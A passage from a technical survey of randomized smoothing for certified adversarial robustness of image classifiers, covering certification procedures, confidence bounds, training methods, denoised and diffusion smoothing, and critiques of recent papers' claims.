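5. If p is above one half, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain, which means returning no answer.

A hundred copies are enough for the guess because one class usually gets most of the votes and a wrong guess does little harm. If the guess is wrong, CERTIFY almost always abstains, because the guessed class has at most half of the vote and its lower bound therefore exceeds one half with probability at most α.

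The copies in step 3 have to be fresh. Suppose two classes each have a true share of exactly one half. If the same votes were used to choose the leading class and to compute the bound, luck in favour of either class could produce a false certificate, so the failure probability would be 2α instead of α. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, print a version that uses one set of copies for both steps, so its failure probability is twice the stated one in the worst case. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (short codes for recognising copies of an image), keeps the two sets separate.

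CERTIFY does not estimate the runner-up's share. A second bound, on that share, would have to hold at the same time as the first. Delattre and colleagues have proposed a confidence interval for this purpose that partitions the classes.

### From counts to a radius

If the true share is q, then k follows a binomial distribution, written Bin(n, q). The Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934, is the value of p that solves

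P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) = α.

If the true share were below the bound, a count of k or more would have a probability below α. Software computes the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. The bound exceeds the true share only when k is among the highest counts, which together have a probability of at most α. In Voráček's example with n = 2 and α = 0.05, counts of 0, 1 and 2 give bounds of 0, 0.025 and 0.224. Even with two votes out of two, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the share is at least 22%, because a coin with a 22.4% chance of heads comes up heads twice in a row 5% of the time.

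In the earlier cat picture example, σ = 0.5 and the true share is 99%. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies come out as "cat", the lower bound with α = 0.001 is 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the radius is 1.145. If the share were known exactly, the radius would be 1.163. The table repeats the calculation for smaller samples with the same proportion of votes, and adds the radius for a unanimous vote.

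| Noisy copies | "Cat" votes | Lower bound | Radius | Radius if unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 1.232 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 0.987 | 1.106 | 1.599 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 | 1.906 |

A published certified accuracy for smoothing may include a few false certificates, so Cohen and colleagues call the figure approximate and give a formula for correcting it. Their ImageNet figure of 49% at radius 0.5 comes from 500 pictures, and the formula gives 99.9% confidence that the true certified accuracy on those pictures is at least 48.0%. The correction is small enough that most papers leave it out.

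Khilji and colleagues traced the false radii of AuditVotes to an error in its released code, where a few lines replace n with the number of copies that pass the confidence filter. The resulting lower bound is correct for the share among the retained copies, but the radius formula requires a lower bound on the share among all copies.

### Prediction and abstention

A user who wants only the smoothed classifier's answer, without a radius, can use a procedure that needs less computation, which Cohen and colleagues call PREDICT. It runs f on n noisy copies of the input and finds the two classes with the most votes, whose counts are n_A and n_B. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have split those n_A + n_B votes so unevenly. If the test's p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than the smoothed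 classifier's true answer is at most α. The proof relies on a theorem by Hung and Fithian, which accounts for choosing the two classes after counting the votes.

With α = 0.001 and all votes going to two classes, PREDICT needs a split of at least 67 to 33 when n is 100. The top class needs about 55.3% of the votes with 1,000 copies and about 51.7% with 10,000. A much smaller share can be enough if the votes are spread over many classes. For example, PREDICT would return "cat" if it had 30 votes, "dog" had five, and the other 65 were spread over classes with fewer than five each. CERTIFY would abstain on the same picture because no class has a majority.

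On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The share of correct answers rose only from 65% to 68% and then 69%, because the smoothed classifier misclassifies most of the pictures on which PREDICT abstained with 100 copies. Using 100 copies therefore loses little accuracy on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can force abstentions by pushing a picture towards a tied vote.

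### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose f returns A on every input, so that the true radius is infinite. All n votes go to A, and the Clopper-Pearson equation becomes pⁿ = α. The lower bound is then α^(1/n), and the radius is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

A unanimous vote gives the largest possible radius, so this is the maximum that CERTIFY can return for any picture and any network. With α = 0.001, it is 3.20σ for 10,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000. The maximum rises very slowly because the tail of the bell curve is so thin. By the formula, certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, rather than the roughly 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues state, and certifying 5σ would take 24 million. A stricter α lowers the maximum only slightly, to 3.68σ for 100,000 copies at α = 0.00001.

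This explains an odd feature of published accuracy curves, which fall gradually as the radius grows and then drop to zero at once. For σ = 0.25 the ceiling is 0.95, and Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at 1.0. For σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.91, and on ImageNet they report 29% at 1.5 and zero at 2.0. The drop comes from the sample size and is not evidence that the classifier becomes vulnerable there. (Their summary table attributes an accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5, which the ceiling rules out. Their detailed results show that the figure belongs to σ = 1.0.)

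Voráček points out that the Clopper-Pearson bound is stricter than it has to be near the ceiling. If the true share is above α^(1/n), no possible count can produce a bound that is too high, so the failure probability there is zero rather than α. His remedy uses the spare allowance by adding a random number W, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and solving

P(Bin(n, p) > k) + W · P(Bin(n, p) = k) = α.

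The failure probability is then exactly α for every share, and Voráček proves that no valid interval is tighter. For a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, the median draw, W = 0.5, raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, and one draw in a hundred raises it to 4.07σ or more. The sudden drop becomes a short slope, but the typical gain is small. The user must also accept the first draw of W, because redrawing until the radius looks good would void the guarantee.

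### Using fewer copies

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use a smaller n. Seferis and colleagues say that two to three orders of magnitude fewer copies are enough, with minimal loss, but the loss depends on the picture. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduces the radius by 14% in the cat example and by 35% for a unanimous vote. For a picture with a 60% share, it reduces the radius by about half, because the lower bound moves much closer to one half.

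They need the saving because they apply smoothing to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in free text. A second model has to classify each answer, for instance as harmful or harmless, before the votes can be counted. If this judge is wrong at a rate ε, and q is the share it reports, the true share is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For q above one half this is larger than q, so they conclude that using q is safe. But their derivation assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless and the judge's only error is to label a fifth of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 56% of all answers harmless, and the procedure certifies "harmless" although most of the answers are harmful. The certificate is still valid for the judge's verdict, but not for whether the answers are actually harmless.

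Fixing the radius in advance gives a larger saving. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, one only has to show that the share exceeds Φ(1), or 84.1%. For a picture with a share of 99%, a hundred copies are usually enough. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) therefore works in stages. It starts with a small sample, stops if the result is clear either way, and otherwise draws a much larger one. Each stage is another chance to issue a false certificate, so with s stages each may use only α/s. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) instead makes a rough estimate of the share from a small first sample, and uses it to choose the smallest sample size that should keep the loss of radius within a set limit.

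Voráček removes the fixed stages by using confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously after every vote. One of his constructions updates the bound only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, 2^k, and allots a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) to that update. These probabilities add up to at most α, however long the sampling continues.

His other construction uses a betting game to test whether the share of "cat" votes could be p. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the share were p. After H "cat" votes out of t, the gambler stakes a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on "cat" and the rest on "not cat". If p is the true share, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so we can rule out p once it does. For the threshold of 84.1%, a run of 55 "cat" votes multiplies the money by more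 than 1,000, which is enough to rule out that share at α = 0.001. A single test planned in advance would need 40 unanimous votes, so being able to stop at any time requires only 15 more.

On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether a picture had a certificate at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for the staged method. At radius 2 the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. These savings apply only to yes-or-no questions about a preset radius. The betting method still needed about 200,000 copies per picture to narrow the share to an interval 0.01 wide.

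### Sampling from a second distribution

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, aim for a larger radius from a similar number of copies. At a share of 60%, the boundary of the worst-case half-space is only 0.25σ from the picture, so even copies with unusually short noise vectors would often land on the wrong side. A real network may classify nearly all of those copies correctly. Taking a separate sample from noise with a capped length can confirm this, which rules out the half-space.

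For each candidate radius, the method finds, among base classifiers that match both measured shares, the one that gives A the smallest share after the perturbation. If that share is above one half, the radius is valid. The Neyman-Pearson lemma no longer identifies the worst case, so Li, Zhang and colleagues solve an optimisation problem with two constraints. They prove that its dual, an easier problem with two unknowns, has the same solution. Sampling gives an interval for each share, so the algorithm uses the least favourable pair of values within these intervals. It also allows for rounding error in the numerical integration, so the certificate is valid except with a small probability.

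In theory, the method certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d if f is always correct on noise vectors shorter than some typical length and the number of input values d is large enough. For d = 150,528 this would be 7.8σ, twice the ceiling for 100,000 ordinary copies. The result requires a noise distribution that spreads the lengths of the noise vectors widely, whereas Gaussian noise concentrates them near σ√d. It also requires the share on short noise vectors to be exactly 1, and N unanimous votes prove only that the share is at least α^(1/N). In simulations by Li and colleagues, this sampling error quickly suppressed the growth with √d. The radii were still larger than the ordinary ones and, unlike them, kept growing noticeably as the sample increased to several hundred thousand copies.

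### Replacing the network with a linear model

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid running the network on noisy copies. They approximate φ, all the network's layers except the last, by a linear function around the picture x, φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε, where ε is the noise and J contains the slopes of φ at x. Gaussian noise in the picture then produces approximately Gaussian scores. They convert these into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and draw 100,000 samples from it, which takes very little computation. They count how often class A has the highest probability, apply the Clopper-Pearson bound, and put the result into the usual radius formula.

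They state that this preserves the formal guarantee, but their proofs don't show that. The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. A separate theorem bounds the difference between that distribution and the one obtained from Gaussian scores, provided the scores vary little. That theorem's bound contains an unspecified constant, and the procedure doesn't subtract this difference from the lower bound. Nothing bounds the error of the linear step, which is accurate only for small noise. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 has a length of about 28, the same as the pixel vector of a mid-grey picture.

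An example with one input value, z, shows how badly the linear step can fail. If the lead of "cat" over "dog" is 1 − 100z², f outputs "cat" only for z between −0.1 and 0.1. At z = 0 the slope is zero, so the linear model predicts a lead of 1 on every noisy copy. But with σ = 0.5, f outputs "cat" on only 16% of the copies, so the smoothed classifier outputs "dog".

Lin and colleagues' experiments show the same kind of gap. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies was 8.4% accurate at radius 0, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes. For the same kind of network, they reported 85.4% with their own method, and 75.2% at radius 1.0. Sampling error in a vote of 100,000 copies is at most about half a percentage point, too little to explain the difference, so the linear model evidently doesn't estimate the smoothed classifier's vote.

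The figures are also not certificates for the linear model, because the radius theorem compares one fixed function at x and at x + δ, while this method builds a new linear model at each input. The 75.2% is not a certified accuracy unless one proves a limit on the difference between the true vote and the approximate one, and subtracts that limit from the lower bound before computing the radius.

### Giving up the guarantee for each input

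Other researchers replace the sampling with a fast prediction of its result. *RRISE* (2026), for example, estimates the radius with a surrogate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also uses a prediction, but still proves a weaker guarantee. Its method, ProxC, approves a picture if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The proof limits how often, on average over future pictures, ProxC approves an answer that an attacker has changed. This limit is 5% in the paper's experiments. It does not apply to any particular picture or class, so an approval is not a certificate in the usual sense.

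To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled pictures. Only pictures that fail it can lead to false approvals, so they choose the lowest threshold at which noisy copies of those pictures pass at a rate of at most α. To allow for an attacker who moves a picture by r, they lower this limit to Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the limit becomes 2.7%.

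For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at that radius, ProxC approved and correctly classified 48.5% of pictures, compared with 56.1% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies. ProxC needed 51 runs of the network per picture, 50 of them to find the majority class. At radius 0.5, the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe another version that runs the full certificate whenever the fast check rejects a picture. At radius 0.14, this version approved about as many pictures as ordinary smoothing, with an average of 829 runs.

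The basic method has no reported result at radius 0.75 because the tightened limit on false approvals is too low for it to meet with 500 calibration pictures. The limit is 0.08%, but with n calibration pictures the estimated rate of false approvals can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2% for 500 pictures. Meeting the limit would take at least 1,200 pictures. A variant that draws 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration picture does reach that radius. Using a vision transformer with a denoiser, it approved 38.9% of pictures there, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate.

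## Making the base classifier cope with noise

The radius theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is right on nearly all noisy copies of a picture. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, a certificate of 0.5 requires the right answer on at least Φ(2), or 97.7%, of them. Standard classifiers fall far short of this. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied smoothing to a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%. Putting a denoiser (a separate model that removes noise) in front of the same network raised this to 33%. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures reached 52% in their comparison, but Cohen and colleagues reported 49% for the same method, so gaps of a few points between papers mean little.

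### Training on noisy pictures

An ordinary network fails on noisy pictures because they are unlike anything in its training set. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 97, so almost no noisy copy is close to the original. Cohen and colleagues point out that the sets of natural and noisy pictures therefore barely overlap, and good performance on one implies little about performance on the other.

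They followed PixelDP in adding fresh Gaussian noise to every training picture and keeping its label. The noise level in training matches the one used for certification, so a developer who wants to offer three noise levels trains three networks. They also suspected that training directly for certified accuracy could work better, and several later methods try this.

The best known is SmoothAdv, from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. It applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. Let F_y(z) be the probability that the network gives the correct class y on input z. The attack looks for a picture x′ within a chosen distance of x that maximises

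−log( average of F_y(x′ + ε) over the noise ε ).

An attack that Cohen and colleagues had suggested takes the logarithm first and then averages. It worked poorly, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies of each candidate picture. The network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 on the first candidate's copies, and 0.4 on both of the second's. The second candidate does more damage, because both of its copies vote for the wrong class. SmoothAdv averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives the second candidate the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80. Averaging the logarithms instead gives a loss of 0.92 for the second candidate and 3.51 for the first, because a single very confident mistake dominates the average, so the attack picks the first.

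For each training picture, SmoothAdv draws between one and eight noise vectors and adds each to a copy of the picture. It estimates the average probability of the correct class from these copies, moves the picture a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. It then adds the same noise vectors to the resulting adversarial picture and trains the network on those copies. Pushing the smoothed classifier's boundary away from the original picture should also raise the share of its noisy copies that the network classifies correctly, which the certificate depends on. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, since it doesn't prepare the network for noise. Neither kind of training proves robustness, so the certificate still comes from running CERTIFY on the finished network.

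Consistency regularisation, which Jeong and Shin proposed in 2020, needs no attack. It adds a penalty to the usual loss, which Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, write as

λ · average of KL(F̂ ‖ F(x + ε)) + η · H(F̂).

F̂ is the network's average prediction over noisy copies of x. KL measures how far the prediction on one copy is from that average, and H is the entropy, which is largest when every class is equally likely. The constants λ and η weight the two terms. If two copies give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first term is 0.12λ, and it falls to zero if both copies give 0.7. The second term gets smaller as the average becomes more confident. Two noisy copies per picture are enough in practice, and Sun and colleagues chose the method because it is the fastest of the competitive options.

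A third method, MACER, trains the network to maximise the certified radius itself. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at the best noise level for each radius. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) collected these results.

| Training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures only | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| Consistency regularisation | 50% | 34% | 17% |
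| MACER | 57% | 31% | 14% |
| SmoothAdv | 56% | 37% | 20% |

The SmoothAdv classifier in the first column had a clean accuracy of 65%, compared with 67% for plain noise training, so the gain at that radius came with only a small loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with pre-training on other images and extra unlabelled data.

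### Putting a denoiser in front

All of these methods produce a new network. The owner of a large classifier may not want to train and maintain a second one, and a customer who uses the classifier through an API cannot retrain it. Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser D in front of the unchanged classifier f, so each noisy copy receives the label f(D(x + ε)). The combination of D and f is the base classifier, and the radius theorem applies to it without a new proof.

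Earlier defences used denoising to remove adversarial perturbations from images, and stronger attacks broke them. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added from a known distribution. The guarantee holds even if an adversarial perturbation survives the denoiser, because the proof already allows for the perturbation's worst possible effect on the vote.

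Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two losses. The first is the mean squared error between the denoised picture and the original, which needs no labels and no classifier. The second, the stability loss, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's predictions on the denoised picture and on the original. It trains the denoiser to preserve whatever the classifier relies on, regardless of how the picture looks. Denoisers trained with the stability loss left strange artefacts in the pictures but gave higher certified accuracy.

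Training the denoiser with the stability loss requires passing gradients back through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The defender can do this with white-box access, which means having the classifier's weights. With black-box access, the defender can only submit pictures and read the answers, so Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using surrogates (other classifiers for the same task) and relied on it also working with the original classifier.

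| Base classifier | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network alone | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| With denoiser, black-box | 31% | 12% | 20% |
| With denoiser, white-box | 33% | 14% | 41% |
| Network trained on noise | 52% | 39% | 45% |

On CIFAR-10, the white-box denoiser came within four points of a network trained on noise, after 600 passes through the training data under the stability loss. That would have taken too much computation on ImageNet, so the denoiser there was trained with squared error and then given 20 passes with the stability loss. The shorter training, rather than the method, may explain some of the remaining gap on ImageNet. The surrogates worked much better on ImageNet, where they were smaller networks of the same family as the target.

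Denoised smoothing was also tested on four commercial services: Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. Each service returns a list of labels with confidence scores, and the top label was taken as the classifier's answer. On 100 ImageNet pictures with σ = 0.25, both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing the service directly. Only 100 noisy copies of each picture were used, to limit the bill. With that many copies and a failure probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of no more than 0.375.

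This was the first certified defence of an online service whose model is secret, but the certificate is valid only if the model hasn't changed since it answered the queries, which a customer can't check. If the provider updates the model, the customer has to certify again and may not know it.

### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise across a wide range of strengths, so Carlini and colleagues placed a published diffusion model in front of a published classifier as the denoiser, without further training of either.

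The only adjustment is to match the two kinds of noise. At timestep t, a diffusion model expects a picture of the form

√a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · (noise with standard deviation 1),

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x plus noise with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that by √a_t gives the picture the right weight, and it gives the noise the right weight too if

σ² = (1 − a_t)/a_t.

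The defender solves this for t, scales the noisy copy by √a_t, and gives the result to the diffusion model together with t. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, so a noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1. This makes a_t ½ and the scaling factor 0.71. One model covers all noise levels, so the defender can change σ by changing t, whereas Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each σ.

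At each step, a diffusion model normally estimates the clean picture, then mixes that estimate with the current picture and some fresh noise to make a slightly less noisy picture for the next step. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate and give it to the classifier. This needs one run of the diffusion model instead of hundreds or thousands and gives better accuracy.

The first estimate approximates the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, so it is blurred where those pictures differ. The full process replaces the blur with sharp detail, but some of it is invented, and the fresh noise added at each step destroys more of the original. In Carlini and colleagues' examples, the full process produced realistic pictures of the wrong thing, while stopping after the first estimate produced blurry pictures that the classifier still classified correctly.

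The fresh noise seems to matter more than the number of steps. A deterministic sampler refines the picture over 18 steps without adding noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised a Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, and a vision transformer's from 50.8% to 54.0%. At σ = 0.25, the gains were 3.7 and 1.2 points, respectively. However, it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy, which is a lot of computation when each certificate takes thousands of copies.

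Even when it denoises in a single step, a diffusion model evidently benefits from training on many noise levels, which may give it an advantage over an ordinary denoiser. Carlini and colleagues trained diffusion models on different ranges of noise and measured how often a vision transformer correctly classified the denoised CIFAR-10 images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

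On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT, a vision transformer of 305 million parameters and 88.6% clean accuracy. This had a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method of any kind and 33% for the original denoised smoothing. At radius 3.0 it reached 13.1%, while the best networks trained on noise reached 23.4%. They suspect that when very little of the image is visible through the noise, even a single denoising step can add features of another class.

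The better classifier accounts for part of the gain at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the same diffusion model gave a certified accuracy of 63.0% with a vision transformer pre-trained on a much larger dataset, but 55.7% with a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The best earlier method without extra data had reached 60.4%. Denoising lets developers use the strongest classifier available instead of building their own, as training on noise requires.

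### The mismatch between denoised and clean pictures

A denoised picture is not a clean one. If the diffusion model estimates the noise as ε̃ when it was really ε, both scaled to standard deviation 1, its output is

x + σ(ε − ε̃).

The classifier therefore receives the original picture plus an error proportional to σ and to how far off the denoiser's noise estimate was. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) measured this error on 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The distance between denoised and clean pictures grew steadily with σ, both in l2 and on a scale designed to match human judgements of similarity.

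Training the classifier to tolerate the diffusion model's errors takes much less computation than retraining the diffusion model to make smaller ones. Carlini and colleagues had already done this in a simple way, by fine-tuning their classifiers on denoised CIFAR-10 images. This raised the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%, above the best earlier result without extra data. The vision transformer, which already coped better with denoised images, gained only 2.5 points.

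Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise rarely produces the worst errors, so the classifier is rarely trained on them. Their method starts with a random noise vector, changes it slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and trains the classifier on the resulting picture. SmoothAdv alters the picture to make the classifier fail and then adds random noise, whereas this method alters only the noise. The altered noise is no longer Gaussian, but this affects only training, because certification still uses fresh Gaussian noise.

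| Classifier behind the diffusion model | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.2% | 23.0% | 62% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 57.0% | 42.8% | 68% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on the worst noise found | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 29% |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the CIFAR-10 improvement, and the search for bad noise adds another four to six points. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 pictures, so the gain from the last step at radius 0.5 is only six pictures. The trend is the same on both datasets, so the gain is probably real, but its size on ImageNet is uncertain. SmoothAdv with extra data still does better at small radii on CIFAR-10, with 74.9% at radius 0.25 against 69.6%.

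### Why no single noise level suits every radius

Raising σ in the radius formula σΦ⁻¹(p) increases the first factor but usually lowers the second. A picture with p = 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58. At σ = 1.0, the same picture has a larger radius only if p stays above 0.72. It may easily do so if the picture shows one large, simple object. If the class depends on fine detail, p may drop below one half, and the picture then has no certificate.

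Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show the effect over a whole test set.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds 3.2σ, the largest that the 10,000 noisy copies used here can certify. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 makes it possible to certify a radius of 3.0, but lowers clean accuracy by 23 percentage points and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 21.

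Papers usually report the best figure in each column, here 71.1%, 54.3%, 38.1%, 29.5% and 13.1%. These figures come from three different smoothed classifiers, and a developer has to choose one before knowing how strong an attack will be.

### Choosing the noise level for each picture

Picking the best σ for each picture breaks the proof, because the theorem compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. If the system picks σ = 0.25 for the original and σ = 1.0 for the attacker's version, the two answers come from different smoothed classifiers, and the certificate for the first doesn't apply to the second. Súkeník and colleagues showed that when σ varies continuously with the input, a Neyman-Pearson proof works only if σ varies very slowly. Other systems stored a region around each test picture and fixed σ inside it, which made the answer for one picture depend on which pictures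 had come before.

Dual Randomized Smoothing (a different method from the 2024 one with a similar name) requires only that σ stay constant near the picture, and uses smoothing to prove that it does. Sun and colleagues train a second network, the variance estimator, that looks at a picture and chooses a noise level from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. They smooth this network with fixed noise at σ = 1.0. CERTIFY then returns the majority choice and a radius R_σ within which that choice can't change. Next, they smooth the classifier with the chosen noise level, which gives an answer and a second radius, R_c. The certified radius of the whole system is

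min(R_σ, R_c).

The proof is short. Within R_σ of the picture, the system always chooses the same σ, so it behaves like ordinary smoothing with that σ, whose answer stays the same within R_c of the picture. Each of the two sampling runs can fail, so each gets half of the failure probability. This reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 with 100,000 copies, σ = 1 and an estimated share of 99%. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

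Suppose the estimator picks σ = 0.25 for the cat picture on 80% of its noisy copies, and the classifier then answers "cat" on 99% of its own noisy copies. Ignoring sampling error, R_σ is 0.84 and R_c is 0.58, so the certificate is the smaller of the two, 0.58. If the estimator picks σ = 0.25 on only 60% of its copies, R_σ drops to 0.25 and so does the certificate, which is less than half of R_c.

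The estimator is trained to predict target probabilities, which come from applying a softmax to each training picture's certified radii at the listed noise levels. Each radius is computed from only 100 noisy copies. If the three radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a target of 71%. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets 36%, because the radii are nearly equal and a wrong choice does little harm. Consistency regularisation makes the estimator's vote more stable, which enlarges R_σ. Finally, the classifier is fine-tuned on pictures denoised at the levels the estimator chooses.

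Sun and colleagues compare Dual Randomized Smoothing mainly with Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that tries several noise levels and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate. On CIFAR-10, Dual Randomized Smoothing has a certified accuracy of 45.3% at radius 0.5 and 34.2% at 0.75, compared with 39.2% and 28.5% for Multiscale. The paper reports these as relative gains of 15.6% and 20.0%, which are about six percentage points each. Dual Randomized Smoothing has lower clean accuracy, 70.5% compared with 76.5%. The ImageNet results include ordinary diffusion denoising at two fixed noise levels.

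| System | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5, unchanged classifier | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0, unchanged classifier | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual, unchanged classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

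The fine-tuned dual system beats Multiscale at the three middle radii but is clearly worse at 2.0. A fixed noise level of 0.5 with an unchanged classifier (first row) does better than the fine-tuned dual system everywhere except at radius 2.0, where the sample size rules out any certificate for the fixed-noise system. On CIFAR-10, the same fixed-noise system also does better at radii 0.5 and 0.75, with 49.5% and 38.2%, about four points more than the fine-tuned dual system. The dual system does better from radius 1.75 upwards, but certified accuracy there is below 10% for every system in the comparison. Sun and colleagues write that their method performs strongly at both small and large radii, which no fixed noise level can do. Their method does avoid the sudden drop to zero, but its accuracy is lower at the radii where most certificates lie.

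The estimator seems to be the weak point. It has to choose a noise level from images with noise of σ = 1.0, at which the ordinary smoothed classifier labels fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Sun and colleagues added 0.75 to the list of noise levels, certified accuracy fell at every radius they tested. At radius 0.5, it fell from 41.3% to 35.0%. Adding levels creates more boundaries between the estimator's choices, so a typical image lies closer to a boundary and R_σ shrinks.

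A better estimator or better classifiers would improve the system, since the theorem allows a different classifier for each noise level. In a CIFAR-10 test with two specialist classifiers, one for σ = 0.25 and one for σ = 1.0, stronger specialists improved the combined system. By the same argument, the estimator could send some images to a network with a deterministic certificate, though Sun and colleagues leave that to future work.

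### How far smoothing is post-hoc

People often call smoothing a post-hoc method because developers can apply it to a classifier after training. How well the label fits in practice depends on what they have to train.

| Variant | Trained for certification | Left unchanged | What has the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing a standard classifier | Nothing | The classifier | The classifier's vote under noise |
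| Noise training, SmoothAdv, consistency, MACER | The classifier | Nothing | The new classifier's vote under noise |
| Denoised smoothing | A denoiser for each σ | The classifier | The vote of denoiser and classifier together |
| Diffusion denoising | Nothing | The classifier and the diffusion model | The vote of diffusion model and classifier together |
| Diffusion denoising with fine-tuning | The classifier, briefly | The diffusion model | The vote of diffusion model and tuned classifier |
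| Dual Randomized Smoothing | The variance estimator and, in the best version, the classifier | The diffusion model | The two-stage system |

Smoothing a standard classifier is entirely post-hoc, but at 4% on ImageNet it is close to useless. Training on noise is not really post-hoc, because the developer has to decide on certification and a noise level before training begins, much as the designer of a Lipschitz-bounded network does. The sampling happens afterwards, but most of the robustness it measures comes from training.

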